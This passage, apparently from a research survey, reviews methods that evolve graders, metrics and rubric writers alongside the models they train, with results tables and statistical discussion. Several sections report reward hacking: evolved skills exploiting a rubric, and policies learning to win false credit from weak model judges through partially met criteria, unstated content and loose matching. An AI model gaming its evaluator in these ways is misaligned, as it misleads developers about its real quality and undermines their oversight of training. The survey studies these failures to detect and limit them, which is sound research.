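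An ablation on proof grading gives limited support for the whole mechanism. With Nemotron 3 Ultra, the full system's grader matched 67.3% of human grades exactly. The match rate was 65.7% in a control where the grader's code could evolve but the evaluator guiding the search stayed fixed. The confidence intervals extend about 10 points on either side. Removing the collected outputs of displaced graders lowered agreement to 58.8%.

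### Metrics built from small detectors

*Who Grades the Grader?* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes Double Ratchet, a system that builds metrics by combining small detectors instead of writing one long prompt. Each detector looks for one flaw. For a report, one detector might look for claims without a source and another for repeated paragraphs. A developer can read such a metric and see which detector lowered a score.

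The search favours combinations that agree with ten labelled items and fit a consensus over many unlabelled outputs, since ten items provide little evidence on their own. A second labelled set, which the search never uses, serves as an audit. The resulting metric then guides a second loop, in which an agent writes, revises and retires its own skills (reusable instructions for doing a task).

These tasks are meant to stand in for ones that have no good metric, so Zhang and colleagues test how much an accurate metric would have improved the agent. They run the same skill loop with correct answers or, where there are none, the best available rubric. If that loop raises an agent's score by 10 points and the loop with the evolved metric raises it by 9, the evolved metric has retained 90% of the gain. Across code generation, database queries and report writing, Double Ratchet retained 88% to 110%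 of the gain. The values above 100% are probably due to chance or a flaw in the comparison metric.

When Zhang and colleagues removed the safeguards based on labelled items, the metric collapsed into a detector that could not distinguish between outputs. This may have happened because a detector that gives every output the same verdict is always consistent with itself. Removing the rules for adding and retiring detectors did not cause a collapse.

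The labels did not prevent reward hacking. On report writing, the skills evolved to exploit the rubric, which an independent judge detected. Adding one detector fixed the problem, and another judge then preferred the new reports to those from before the evolution in 77% of the pairs where it had a preference. That judge was also a model, so its verdicts are subject to the weaknesses described earlier.

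### Updating the grader without labels

*DUET* (Gao, Pal and colleagues, 2026) relies less on labels. It alternates between improving a grader and improving the "solver" agent it grades. In odd rounds, an update agent examines the grader's reports alongside the files and actions it graded, then revises the grader's instructions. In even rounds, it uses the grader's feedback to revise the solver's instructions. Changing only one of them per round makes a change in the scores easier to explain. The number of edits allowed shrinks over time.

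DUET's training updates use no reference answers or quality labels. After each round, DUET tests the solver and the grader on a labelled validation set, saves the best version of each, and stops when neither improves. Unlike the Red Queen system, DUET uses a revised grader immediately, and the labels only help choose a version afterwards. A bad revision can therefore misdirect the solver for several rounds.

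Gao and colleagues report that both agents improved on four benchmarks of spreadsheet editing, tool use and question answering. Starting from a minimal grader, DUET produced better solvers than two established methods, GEPA and SkillOpt, even when those methods used the benchmarks' own reference evaluators. DUET did about as well when it ran for a fixed number of rounds without the validation set, so the improvement does not come mainly from picking versions that happened to score well, at least on tasks where the update agent can inspect the files and spot errors.

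DUET returns most often to tasks whose scores have changed most, on the theory that there is still something to learn from them. But an inconsistent grader also produces changing scores, so the system may spend much of its effort on tasks that the grader cannot judge.

*Verify by Doing* (Lin, Chen and colleagues, 2026) replaces the anchor set with a comparison of evidence. The current and the proposed evaluator inspect the same outputs with tools, for example by reading cells in a spreadsheet, and each writes a report. A fixed reviewer model compares the two reports twice, with their order reversed the second time. The proposed evaluator takes over only if the reviewer prefers its report both times.

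The table shows the percentage of tasks solved in workflow automation and in banking conversations.

| Method | Workflows | Banking |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed-evaluator search (HGM) | 31.8 | 41.2 |
| Red Queen method without labels | 33.7 | 41.2 |
| Verify by Doing, evaluator never updated | 35.4 | 47.1 |
| Verify by Doing | 37.0 | 49.5 |
| Search using the benchmark's own scores | 42.6 | 56.4 |

Updating the evaluator added 1.6 and 2.4 points, about as much as the results varied between runs. The second row is an adaptation of the Red Queen method in which Lin and colleagues replaced its labels with the agent's own observations. It beat the fixed evaluator by 1.9 points on one benchmark and matched it on the other. This suggests that the method's epochs and evaluator replacement accomplish little without labels, though it is not a fair test of the original, which depends on them.

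### Evaluators written as programs

A proposed evaluator can also be ordinary code. A program takes almost no compute to run, gives the same verdict every time, and lets people see which evidence it used.

*Can Programs Replace LLM Judges?* (Agichtein, Dhole and colleagues, 2026) tests this on search engines, where graders decide how relevant each document is to a query. In the ExecJudges method, Claude Opus 5.5 writes Python programs once per topic, and the programs then grade every document without calling a language model again.

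For the query "when was the salvation army founded", a model-written program searches each passage for the organisation's name, words about founding, and the years 1865 and 1878. It checks whether the passage is on the subject, contains some answer, contains an exact answer, and is mainly about the query. A fixed formula turns these four results into a grade from 0 to 3, so the model that writes the program cannot change the scale.

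The model separately writes three programs for each topic. The final grade is the average of the programs' grades, rounded down, because single programs tend to grade too generously. For example, one passage mentions 1878 as the year the name came into use but does not say when the organisation was founded. The programs gave it 1, 0 and 1, which average 0.67 and round down to 0. Human assessors from NIST, the US standards institute that runs these tests, had also given it 0.

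On three collections, ExecJudges agreed with NIST assessors about as well as Claude Sonnet 5.5 did when it read the passages itself. The programs cost $0.17 to $0.49 per topic to write. When Agichtein and colleagues ranked search systems by the programs' grades, Kendall's tau with the official rankings was 0.87 to 0.94.

The claim of parity with Sonnet rests on two collections used to develop the method and a third used as a pilot. The prompts were frozen before testing on four others. When the model also saw 16 human labels per topic, the programs agreed with NIST better than trained classifiers did with the same labels on all seven collections. They also beat language-model judges given the same labels on some collections and came within about 0.05 of them in Krippendorff's alpha on the rest.

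These programs match words, parse text and compare documents, which suits queries with a definite answer. A program for the blood-test question could check that a reply mentions potassium, but it would have trouble checking whether the explanation was correct. If developers used it in training, a policy could learn to include the right words without explaining anything.

Grading code can also fail to find the answer it is meant to check. *Grading the Grader* (2026) examines data-analysis systems, where a program must first find the final answer in a long output. A strict grader recognised 60 percentage points more of the correct answers when a search for key phrases replaced a rule that took the last number. A language model that read the full output needed no such rule and recognised 70 of 72 correct answers (97%).

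### When reality supplies the labels

Engineers can often measure how good a design is, but only with slow simulations or physical experiments. *Janus* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) uses programs as fast proxy evaluators to choose which designs to test this way.

A fixed proxy can fail badly. Liu and colleagues trained one to predict the brightness of a fluorescent protein, using variants close to the natural sequence, then searched for variants it scored highly. As the search moved further from the natural sequence, the predicted brightness rose to about 5.6 while the measured brightness fell to about 2.9.

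In Janus, a language model writes the structure of each proxy, such as an equation for the point where a network becomes congested, and the proxy's numerical parameters come from real results. This helps when data is scarce. With 12 simulations to learn from, one such proxy located the congestion point in new networks with an average error of 0.5 steps on the test scale, compared with 2.125 for the best conventional model.

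The system chooses proxies mainly by how well they identify the best designs, because an error about two mediocre designs does no harm. It then adjusts each proxy's standing separately for different kinds of design:

$$F=(1-\alpha)\,F_{\text{archive}}+\alpha\,g,\qquad \alpha=\frac{n}{n+\kappa}.$$

$F_{\text{archive}}$ is the proxy's score on stored results, and $g$ measures how often the designs of this kind that the proxy recommended turned out to be improvements, and by how much. $n$ is the number of the proxy's recommendations tested so far, and $\kappa$ sets how quickly new evidence gains weight. With $\kappa=10$, $F_{\text{archive}}$ and $g$ have equal weight after ten tests.

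Janus accepts a design only after it passes a real test, whatever its proxy score, so a faulty proxy can waste tests but cannot put a bad design into the population from which new designs develop. On five tasks, including battery charging and chemical reactors, Janus achieved 99% of the improvement of a search without proxies, using 59.1% fewer real tests on average. This comparison does not separate the benefit of having a proxy from the benefit of updating it.

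Every real test adds a new label, often for the kind of design the search currently favours. Such labels are harder to get for medical replies or research reports, where each one takes an expert's time.

### How often an anchor set can be reused

Developers without a stream of new labels test one evaluator after another on the same items, so the best score overstates accuracy. Using the cautious estimate, the 5th percentile, does not prevent this. If 50 candidates are each right 80% of the time and err independently, the highest scorer would typically get about 88 of 100 anchor items right, which gives a 5th percentile of 0.81, still above its true accuracy. Candidates descended from one another make similar errors, which reduces the overstatement but does not remove it.

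With only ten items, as in Double Ratchet, chance can inflate a detector's score much more. If 100 detectors guessed at random, the chance that at least one would match nine or more of ten balanced labels is about 66%. Double Ratchet therefore needs both the consensus over unlabelled outputs and the unread second set.

A standard result from statistics, Hoeffding's inequality, gives a rough limit. If a developer fixes $k$ evaluators in advance and tests them all on $n$ randomly chosen items, then with 95% probability every measured accuracy lies within

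$$\eta=\sqrt{\frac{\ln(40k)}{2n}}$$

of the true one. With 100 items, this margin is 14 points for one evaluator and 20 for a hundred. With 1,000 items, the margins are 4 and 6 points. The formula is pessimistic, but it shows that testing a hundred evaluators instead of one requires only 2.25 times as many labels for the same margin.

That figure assumes that candidates don't depend on earlier anchor results. In an evolving search, new evaluators descend from those that scored well, so each round can carry over some of the previous round's luck. The Red Queen system slows this by hiding the anchor items and individual results from the model that writes evaluators, but the scores still influence which evaluators are kept.

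The guarantees of Iacob and colleagues have a similar limit. They prove that a full comparison on the anchor set raises the evaluator's score at every replacement, and that 100 equally weighted items allow at most 100 replacements. Both results concern accuracy on those same items, so an evaluator could improve on them each time without getting better on new cases. Their combined guarantee for the cautious estimates also weakens with each selection. If each estimate has a 5% chance of being too high, the guaranteed probability that all of them hold falls from 95% after one selection to 45% after 11, the number of replacements on DeepSWE.

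A stricter promotion rule makes it less likely that a challenger replaces the incumbent by chance. Suppose a challenger corrects 12 of the incumbent's errors on 100 items and makes 8 new ones. It is 4 points ahead, but a challenger that was only as accurate as the incumbent, and differed from it on 20 items, would do at least that well about a quarter of the time. *Closed-Loop Agent Evaluation* (2026) shows how to set thresholds for promoting a new version of an agent. It randomly splits the same set of users into two halves 4,000 times to measure how large a difference chance produces. When thresholds were set on half of the splits, seven metrics together gave a false alarm in 4.5% of the other splits.

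More labels cannot fix a measure that rewards the wrong thing. In *LLM-Assisted Stance Detection in Scientific Discourse* (2026), an automated loop revised the prompt that models used to rate the positions taken in scientific texts. Agreement reached 0.81 on held-out texts, but 98% of the scores were exactly in the middle of the band the model had chosen. Models that picked the same band therefore gave identical scores, and the finer scale added no information. Later versions had to pass checks against this. The share of scores away from the middle rose from about 10% to 56%, and measured agreement fell.

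An anchor set also becomes less useful as the policy changes. Dietz argues in *LLM-Judge-as-a-System* that search systems which use a model judge internally drift towards outputs that the judge recognises, and that a fixed set of human labels then no longer tests the judge meaningfully. Dietz proposes new human work in every evaluation cycle. For the blood-test evaluator, physicians could label a few dozen of the policy's latest replies after each promotion. The developer would add these to the anchor set and keep a separate set of labels for one final test.

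## Training the rubric writer together with the model it grades

A developer can also train the rubric writer while the policy trains, so that the criteria change with the responses. The methods differ mainly in what they reward the rubric writer for, which determines what counts as a good criterion.

### When every response gets the same score

Most of these methods use an algorithm called GRPO, which compares several responses to the same prompt. A response with score $R_j$ gets the advantage

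$$A_j=\frac{R_j-\text{mean}(R)}{\text{standard deviation}(R)},$$

and training makes responses with a positive advantage more probable. Suppose three of eight replies to the blood-test question explain the potassium reading. A criterion about potassium then moves the policy towards those three. Later in training, all eight replies explain it. If they also meet every other criterion, all the advantages are zero and the policy learns nothing from the prompt.

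*Co-Evolving LLM Evaluators and Policies via DynamicRubric* (2026) makes the same point with a short derivation. Shifting a small amount of probability $\varepsilon$ from response $j$ to response $i$ changes the expected score by $\varepsilon(R_i-R_j)$, so the direction in which the policy should move depends only on the gap between the two scores.

Near-ties can be worse than exact ties because the advantage formula divides by the spread of the scores. If seven replies score 0.90 and one scores 0.89, the lower one gets an advantage of about −2.6, the same as if it had scored 0.10. One wrong verdict on a minor criterion can therefore change the policy as much as a serious fault would.

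A fixed rubric also leaves out some relevant criteria. In *Online Rubrics Elicitation from Pairwise Comparisons*, Rezaei, Vacareanu and colleagues (2025) give the example of a question about how to test for carbon dioxide, with a rubric that rewards any mention of limewater turning milky. An answer that adds the useful fact that the reaction is specific to carbon dioxide gets full marks, but so does one that adds an irrelevant detail about solubility. Rezaei and colleagues prove that the error in a training step is at most proportional to the total weight of the missing criteria. Adding the right criteria therefore tightens the bound, but the proof doesn't show how to identify them.

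### Adding criteria from comparisons

OnlineRubrics, a method by Rezaei and colleagues, starts with human-written rubrics and adds criteria during training. As in DR Tulu, the model that writes the new criteria is not being trained. At each step, the current policy and a control model each write eight responses to a prompt. The control is either the policy before any training or the policy from the previous step. OpenAI's o3-mini compares the responses in pairs, looks for differences that the rubric does not cover, and turns the useful ones into weighted criteria. It then removes duplicates, which leaves about eight new criteria to add to the human-written ones.

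To test whether the comparison matters, Rezaei and colleagues also had o3-mini write criteria from single responses. The policy was Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. The first two columns show its scores on held-out questions with human-written rubrics. The last two show how often a model judge preferred its answer on AlpacaEval, a chat benchmark, before and after correcting for length.

| Rubrics used in training | General questions | Expert questions | AlpacaEval | AlpacaEval, length-corrected |
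|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human-written only | 61.0 | 39.2 | 46.4 | 28.0 |
| Plus a fixed generic list | 59.4 | 39.7 | 44.4 | 30.3 |
| Plus criteria from single responses | 62.9 | 40.9 | 48.1 | 29.4 |
| Plus criteria from pairs (previous policy as control) | 63.2 | 41.5 | 55.0 | 30.4 |

On the held-out questions, most of the gain came from adding criteria based on actual responses, and comparing pairs of responses contributed 0.3 to 0.6 points. On AlpacaEval, the lead of pairs over single responses shrinks from 6.9 points to 1.0 after the length correction, so longer answers probably account for much of that lead.

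### Rewarding criteria that rank a pair correctly

Li, Xin and colleagues (2026), in *EvoLM*, train the rubric writer directly. They start from a pair of responses, $a^+$ and $a^-$, of which the first is supposed to be better. The rubric writer sees only the question. A small frozen judge, Qwen3-1.7B, scores both responses with the rubric, and the rubric writer's reward is

$$0.7\,\big[J(a^+)-J(a^-)\big]+0.3\,F,$$

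where $J$ is the judge's score from 0 to 1, and $F$ is 1 if the judge's software can read the rubric's format and 0 otherwise. A readable rubric under which the two responses score 0.8 and 0.5 earns 0.7 × 0.3 + 0.3 = 0.51. The format term matters because, without it, the share of readable rubrics fell from over 85% to 23%.

The same Qwen3-8B model plays rubric writer and policy, with 50 training steps in one role and then 50 in the other. Nobody labels the pairs. They come from the policy in three ways:

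- *Earlier and later responses.* The current policy's response counts as better than one it wrote 20 to 100 steps earlier.
- *A guessed question.* The policy reads a response, guesses what question it answers, and answers the guessed question. This second answer counts as worse for the original question.
- *With and without a rubric.* A response written with the rubric in view counts as better than one written without it.

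The criteria became more concrete during training. The share that were only labels, such as "clarity", fell from 21.9% to 0.3%, and the share that contained a specific expected value rose from 6.9% to 19.3%. For one geometry problem, the rubric put 80% of its weight on whether the response gave a maximum area of 144. To grade that criterion, the judge only has to look for a number, which even a very small model can do.

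Changing the rubrics does not by itself prevent tied scores. Chen, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Reward-Adaptive Co-Evolution of Policy and Rubric*, retrained a model on EvoLM's fixed schedule and tested it on 100 prompts. Through step 800, all responses to the same prompt received identical scores for 27% to 32% of the prompts, and at step 1,000 they did so for 44%.

Their own method, RACE, decides when to train the rubric writer by looking at the scores. If the scores for a prompt hardly differ, the system checks the wording and meaning of the responses. Where the responses themselves are nearly the same, no rubric could usefully separate them, and the system leaves the prompt out of the policy update. Where the responses differ, the system blames the rubric and stores a high-scoring and a low-scoring response for the rubric writer to practise on. Policy training stops when too many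 prompts have high, nearly equal scores, and resumes when the rubric writer stops improving. A new rubric earns

$$\text{clip}\!\left(\frac{m_{\text{new}}}{\max(|m_{\text{old}}|,\,0.05)},\,-1,\,1\right),$$

where $m$ is the gap between the two stored responses under the new or old rubric, and "clip" limits the result to between −1 and 1. If the gap grows from 0.10 to 0.15, the new rubric earns the maximum of 1. Ties became less common but did not disappear. Over the whole of RACE's training, 24.5% of prompts still produced identical scores.

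### Rewarding criteria that split the current responses

Ding, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *EvoRubrics*, update both models at every step. (This is a different method from EvoRubric.) The policy and the rubric writer share one Qwen3 model but have separate small sets of trainable weights. Training uses the 4,000 easier questions in HealthBench, each with a rubric from physicians. One step goes as follows:

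1. The policy writes four replies to a question, and the rubric writer writes several rubrics for it.
2. DeepSeek-V3.2, the judge, scores every reply under every rubric.
3. Each reply's reward is its average score across the rubrics.
4. Each rubric's reward is the average of four terms: the standard deviation of the replies' scores under it, how much its criteria differ from one another in meaning, its similarity to the physicians' rubric as rated by the judge, and how much the replies improve when the policy revises them with its help. The physicians' rubric measures that improvement.
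5. GRPO updates the policy's weights and then the rubric writer's.

Here is an invented example with two rubrics:

| | Rubric A | Rubric B | Reply's reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reply 1 | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.85 |
| Reply 2 | 0.7 | 0.8 | 0.75 |
| Reply 3 | 0.5 | 0.8 | 0.65 |
| Reply 4 | 0.3 | 0.8 | 0.55 |
| Standard deviation | 0.22 | 0 | |

Rubric B gives the policy no information because it doesn't separate the replies. Suppose both rubrics score 0.3 for variety, A and B score 0.8 and 0.9 for similarity to the physicians' rubric, and revising with them improves the replies by 0.10 and 0.02. With separation scores of 0.22 for A and 0 for B, A's reward is (0.22 + 0.3 + 0.8 + 0.10) / 4, or 0.36, and B's is 0.31. If A's similarity score were 0.5, its reward would be only 0.28, less than B's. Similarity to the physicians' rubric can therefore outweigh separating the replies.

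In DynamicRubric, the rubric writer reads the policy's current responses before it writes anything. If a share $\bar v_m$ of those responses meets criterion $m$, the rubric earns

$$\frac{\sum_m w_m\,\bar v_m(1-\bar v_m)}{\sum_m w_m}.$$

A criterion that four of eight responses meet adds 0.25 to the reward before weighting, one that seven meet adds 0.11, and one that all eight meet adds nothing. But "uses headings" would also add 0.25 if half the responses had them. Reversing every verdict would leave the reward unchanged, so the reward doesn't depend on whether meeting a criterion makes a response better or worse.

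A second reward therefore favors rubrics that score better responses higher. The judge applies the same rubric to seven other responses to the prompt, taken from a public dataset that ranks them from best to worst. This reward is larger when the rubric's scores reproduce that order, especially near the top. The rubric writer has no access to these seven responses, so it cannot write criteria that fit only them.

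The DynamicRubric paper also compares current and outdated rubric writers. After one round of policy training, a rubric writer updated on the new policy's responses led to larger gains on all four chat and writing benchmarks than the previous version did. Further training on the old policy's responses sometimes made the rubric writer worse.

### Step scores that must add up to a known outcome

An agent that searches for an answer may take several good steps and one bad one, and a single score for the whole run does not show which was which. Tian, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *ARCO*, train a model to write three criteria for each step and score the step from −1 to 1. The tasks have known answers, so a run's outcome $R$ is 1 if the final answer matches exactly and 0 if not. The step scores $s_t$ must add up to that outcome, and the model's error is

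$$\Big(\sum_t s_t-R\Big)^2.$$

One of the paper's examples asks for the founding year of the university where Sergei Tokarev was a professor. If an agent finds the university, looks up its founding year and answers correctly, scoring those three steps 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 gives no error, and neither does scoring them 0.2, 0.3 and 0.5, because both sets add up to 1. Only patterns across many runs can show which steps deserve the credit. An agent that guesses the year correctly without searching also gets a total of 1.

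This error trains the scores but not the wording of the criteria. Tian and colleagues first have GPT-5.4 write example criteria and scores, train the model to imitate them, and then penalise it for drifting from that wording. The criteria may therefore not explain the scores. Given a rubric and four candidate steps, GPT-4o-mini picked the step the rubric was written for 42% to 55% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing.

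### How much the policies gained

The table compares each method with the best fixed-rubric method in its own paper.

| Method | Policy | Test | Fixed rubrics | Method | What scored the test |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OnlineRubrics | Qwen2.5-7B | Expert questions | 39.7 | 41.5 | Gemini 2.5 Pro, with human-written rubrics |
| EvoLM | Qwen3-8B | Average of 12 benchmarks | 67.6 | 69.3 | Mostly answer keys and programs |
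| RACE | Qwen3-8B | Average of 8 benchmarks | 71.1 | 73.0 | Answer keys and programs |
| EvoRubrics | Qwen3-4B | HealthBench Hard | 27.8 | 36.6 | DeepSeek-V3.2, with physicians' rubrics |
| DynamicRubric | Qwen3-8B | AlpacaEval 2 | 58.5 | 67.1 | DeepSeek-V4-Flash |
| ARCO | Qwen3-4B | HotpotQA (questions needing two facts) | 38.0 | 42.8 | Exact match with the answer |

OnlineRubrics, EvoRubrics and DynamicRubric all use model judges for both the training rewards and the final results. The risk of inflated scores is greatest for EvoRubrics, which uses DeepSeek-V3.2 for both, so a policy that learned to exploit that judge would also get a higher final score. Ding and colleagues also ran each experiment only once, and with Qwen3-8B the lead over fixed rubrics shrank from 8.9 points to 3.9. The DynamicRubric result is more convincing on the risk of judge exploitation, because the policies trained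 with it also came out ahead when GPT-4.1 regraded the answers. They also beat the untrained model on separate tests in maths, science and coding.

EvoLM, RACE and ARCO avoid the problem by testing mainly on tasks with checkable answers, but such tasks need rubrics least. EvoLM's lead comes entirely from the two coding benchmarks, and on the other ten it is level with the best fixed-rubric method. On AlpacaEval, the only open-ended benchmark of the twelve, EvoLM scored 42.2, while a policy trained on rubrics from an untrained Qwen3-8B scored 45.9.

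A version of EvoLM that trains the rubric writer first and then freezes it averaged 68.3, so training the rubric writer together with the model it grades added 1.0 point. Other changes to the settings, such as the length of each phase or the size of the judge, gave averages between 66.5 and 69.5.

RACE's baseline figures are identical to those in the EvoLM paper, so Chen and colleagues probably reused them. Differences in set-up could therefore explain part of RACE's lead. Their ablations are better evidence. The average fell from 73.0 to 71.3 when they returned to phases of 50 steps, and to 70.8 when they let the policy train on prompts with nearly equal scores.

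ARCO's gain looks smaller beside methods that use no rubrics. On HotpotQA, R1-Searcher, which rewards only correct final answers, reached 41.0%, nine questions out of 500 behind ARCO. Using the same three criteria for every step lowered ARCO's result to 38.0%, below the 39.8% it reached with no written criteria. On 2WikiMultiHopQA, however, the fixed criteria did better than none, 63.8% to 62.4%.

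### Use in a deployed product

The DynamicRubric paper reports that a model trained with its method, based on Tencent's WeLM-V4-80B-A3B, now writes all the AI answers in WeChat Search, which handles tens of millions of requests a day. In a trial with live users, the model beat the previous production model on search volume, time spent and positive user behaviour by statistically significant margins, but Tencent withholds their size.

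These measures record what users did, so they do not depend on a model judge. But people may spend longer with an answer because it is useful or because it is hard to follow. The trial's only comparison was with the previous model, so it does not show whether fixed rubrics would have done as well.

Chen and colleagues cite the technical report on Kimi K2, an open model from Moonshot AI, as an example of rubric rewards for agents. This example shows that developers use rubrics to train released models, but not that they train the rubric writer alongside those models.

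### Whether writer and policy can agree on a wrong standard

Li and colleagues describe EvoLM as self-improvement without external supervision. It uses no human labels during training, but it still gets outside information from the training prompts, Qwen3-8B's existing knowledge, and a judge that somebody else trained. The assumption that later responses are better adds no outside information, and it holds only if training is already working.

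Training the two together risks a feedback loop. Suppose an early rubric for the blood-test question happens to favour replies that list many possible diseases. The policy then starts to list more diseases in its later replies than in its earlier ones. Since the later replies count as better, the rubric writer can be rewarded for the criterion "lists at least five possible causes", which separates the pairs very well, and the policy learns to list still more diseases. Only the judge could interrupt this, by not following the rubric, and a 1.7-billion-parameter model that has learned to match text against criteria is unlikely to do that.

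Specific criteria carry a related risk, because a rubric that states the expected answer gives the policy credit for agreeing with the rubric writer. In EvoLM, the policy and the rubric writer are the same model, so they are likely to make the same mistakes. If the model calculates a maximum area of 169, it may write that number into both the rubric and the response.

EvoLM's ablations do not settle how often this happens. The policy averaged 69.3 with pairs of earlier and later responses, and 68.6 with either of the other two kinds of pair. With all three kinds together, which the paper describes as the default, it averaged 67.8. Li and colleagues also varied the size of the judge:

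| Judge | Correct choices on RewardBench 2 | Policy average |
|---|---|---|
| 0.6B | 22.1% | 67.9 |
| 1.7B | 46.0% | 69.3 |
| 4B | 61.6% | 66.5 |
| 8B | 59.5% | 67.1 |
| 14B | 67.6% | 69.0 |

The smallest judge did no better than guessing on RewardBench 2, where most items offer four responses. Yet the policy trained with it beat those trained with two larger judges. Li and colleagues conclude that a small judge is enough. But the policy average may be a poor test of the standard, since a nearly uninformative evaluator produces almost the same result as a good one. Training with the pairs in random order would help distinguish these explanations, but it is not among the seven design choices they varied.

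EvoLM's rubrics and expert rubrics put 58.4% of response pairs in the same order on HealthBench and 59.3% on ResearchQA, a set of research questions. GPT-4.1's rubrics agreed with the expert ones on 52.5% and 51.0% of pairs, and guessing would give 50%. The rubric writer therefore learned something that experts also value, although its rubrics still disagreed with theirs on about two pairs in five.

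RACE relies even more on its own past judgments, because the old rubric decides which stored response is better. Suppose the old rubric scored two responses 0.90 and 0.88, but the second was actually better. A new rubric that correctly scored the second higher, say 0.5 and 0.8, would earn −1, the lowest possible reward. If the old scores were equal, a fixed tie-breaking rule sets the order, and the rubric writer is trained to reproduce an arbitrary choice. RACE's rubrics still led to the correct choice on 49.2% of RewardBench 2 items, compared with 46.0% for EvoLM's, so such errors did not dominate.

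The most direct evidence comes from Ding and colleagues, who trained a version of EvoRubrics that measures improvement with the generated rubric itself instead of the physicians' rubrics. The table gives results for Qwen3-4B. The first two columns show the percentage of available points, MT-Bench scores conversation from 1 to 10, and FollowBench shows the percentage of instructions followed completely.

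| Training | HealthBench Hard | RaR-Medicine | MT-Bench, first turn | FollowBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 23.8 | 45.7 | 7.50 | 38.8 |
| Fixed physicians' rubrics | 27.8 | 42.2 | 6.04 | 32.5 |
| EvoRubrics | 36.6 | 60.5 | 7.74 | 53.9 |
| EvoRubrics without physicians' rubrics | 34.0 | 41.7 | 6.55 | 34.5 |

Without the physicians' rubrics, the policy kept about four-fifths of the gain on HealthBench but got worse on the other three tests. This would happen if the rubric writer and policy had converged on a standard that works only for prompts like those in training. However, the fixed physicians' rubrics caused similar losses, so training on a single medical dataset may be part of the cause. The physicians' rubrics seem to have helped most when combined with criteria that kept changing.

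In DynamicRubric, removing the ranked responses lowered average accuracy on six preference datasets only from 58.1% to 56.9%, whereas removing the reward for separating responses lowered it to 52.7%. This may be partly because ties appear to count as errors in these tests, so a rubric writer that learns to separate responses scores higher even if it learns nothing about quality. The judge's own knowledge may also help determine which response ranks higher.

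ARCO has the firmest outside check, because a wrong final answer lowers the total regardless of the criteria. Where no answer key exists, a developer can at least test EvoLM's assumption that later responses are better than earlier ones, by having experts compare 100 pairs without knowing which response is which. If the experts prefer the later response in only about half the pairs, later responses are no better overall, and the rubric writer is learning to reward change rather than improvement.

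## What happens when a model is optimised against the judge

A policy can also learn to exploit a fixed rubric if the judge credits criteria that the response does not meet, or if the rubric leaves out something important. Suppose the blood-test rubric requires advice to repeat the test within a week. If the judge accepts "consider a repeat test at some point", a better judge would fix the problem by rejecting the reply. But suppose the reply gives the right advice and then adds two pages of invented causes, which no criterion covers. Every verdict is then correct, so a better judge would give the reply the same score.

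Mahmoud and colleagues designed their experiments to tell these faults apart. They trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct four times, twice on about 12,500 medical prompts and twice on about 19,800 science prompts, with rubrics from RubricHub. In each field, one run used a weak judge, GPT-4o-mini, and the other a strong one, GPT-OSS-120B. All other training settings were the same.

The reference panel (GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6) took no part in training. It graded the policy's responses with the same rubrics and grading prompt as the training judge, so any difference in score comes from the judge. The panel also compared responses without seeing the rubrics, to look for faults in the rubrics.

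### How false credit grows during training

Every 25 training steps, Mahmoud and colleagues had the policy answer 300 test prompts in its field. They then picked out the criteria that the training judge credited now but had not credited at the previous check. The exploitation rate is the weighted share of these newly credited criteria that all three panel members reject:

$$E=\frac{\sum_k w_k N_k J_k}{\sum_k w_k N_k}$$

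Here $w_k$ is the weight of criterion $k$, $N_k$ is 1 if the training judge newly credits it, and $J_k$ is 1 if the whole panel rejects it. Suppose the judge newly credits three criteria for the blood-test reply, with weights of 5, 3 and 2. If the whole panel rejects only the one with weight 3, the exploitation rate is 3/10, or 30%.

| | Weak judge | Strong judge |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement with the panel before training, medical | 82.9% | 92.1% |
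| Agreement with the panel before training, science | 75.8% | 92.1% |
| Exploitation rate, medical | rose from 39% to 65% | 15% to 21%, no upward trend |
| Exploitation rate, science | rose from 63% to 75% | 19% to 28%, no upward trend |

By the end of the weak medical run, about two-thirds of the new credit the policy received was false. That share may have risen partly because the policy stopped improving and so earned few genuine new credits. The panel's score for the policy rose from 0.25 to 0.38 by step 250 and was 0.36 at step 450, while the training judge's score kept rising until about the end.

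The policy from the weak medical run also got worse on an outside test of 1,000 HealthBench questions graded by GPT-4.1. Its score rose from 21.4 to 29.3 points by step 200, then fell to 27.7 by step 450. The paper reports this loss as 25% of the earlier gain, but it is 19% when calculated from the paper's own scores. The strong run reached 31.9 at step 350 and was still at 31.6 at step 450.

Using a larger policy did not prevent the problem. With the weak medical judge, the exploitation rate for policies of 14 and 32 billion parameters also started at about 39% and rose by about 25 percentage points. The panel did give the larger policies higher scores overall.

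In *Rubric Dropout* (2026), Yang, Guo and colleagues found a steeper decline with newer policies. They trained Qwen3 models on RubricHub rubrics with GPT-4o-mini as the judge, and every 20 steps had Claude Sonnet 4.6 grade the models' responses to separate test questions. In the science run with the 8-billion-parameter model, the score Claude gave peaked at 67.5% near step 200 and fell to about 46% by step 600. Both studies come from Scale AI and share a rubric collection and a weak judge, so the replication is only partly independent. Gao, Schulman and Hilton described the same rise and fall in 2022 for reward models trained to predict a score.

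Such a difference between judges is hard to predict from ordinary agreement figures. On about 3,200 medical criteria with expert labels, GPT-4o-mini had a macro-F1 of 0.763 and GPT-OSS-120B had 0.802. Despite this gap of only four points, the policies trained with these judges behaved very differently, because training reinforces outputs that exploit a judge's errors.

Measured against the same labels, members of the reference panel scored 0.797 to 0.809 on these medical criteria, about the same as GPT-OSS-120B, the strong judge. When the panel unanimously rejects something that GPT-OSS-120B accepts, the panel is probably right more often than not, but some of the 15% to 28% counted as exploitation may be correct credit. Mahmoud and colleagues call their rates lower bounds because a single panel member's acceptance is enough to exclude a case, but the rates are lower bounds only if the unanimous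 rejections are correct.

### Three kinds of false credit

Mahmoud and colleagues collected 53,447 cases of false credit from the four runs. For each one, GPT-5.4 read the explanations of the training judge and the panel and wrote a sentence on why the training judge had been too generous. A smaller model then sorted these sentences into three groups:

- **Partial satisfaction (36.0%).** The criterion has several requirements and the response meets only some of them, like the reply that advises a repeat test without saying when.
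- **Unstated content (34.6%).** The judge fills in something the response never says. For example, a reply recommends a repeat test, and the judge also credits it with explaining why one is needed.
- **Loose matching (29.4%).** The response covers the right topic but does not make the required point. A reply that describes what potassium does in the body gets credit for explaining that this patient's reading is high.

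The weak judge made about seven times as many of these errors as the strong one, but the mix of error types was nearly the same for both and barely changed during training. The policy therefore only needed to produce more responses of the kind the judge already scored wrongly, without finding an unusual exploit.

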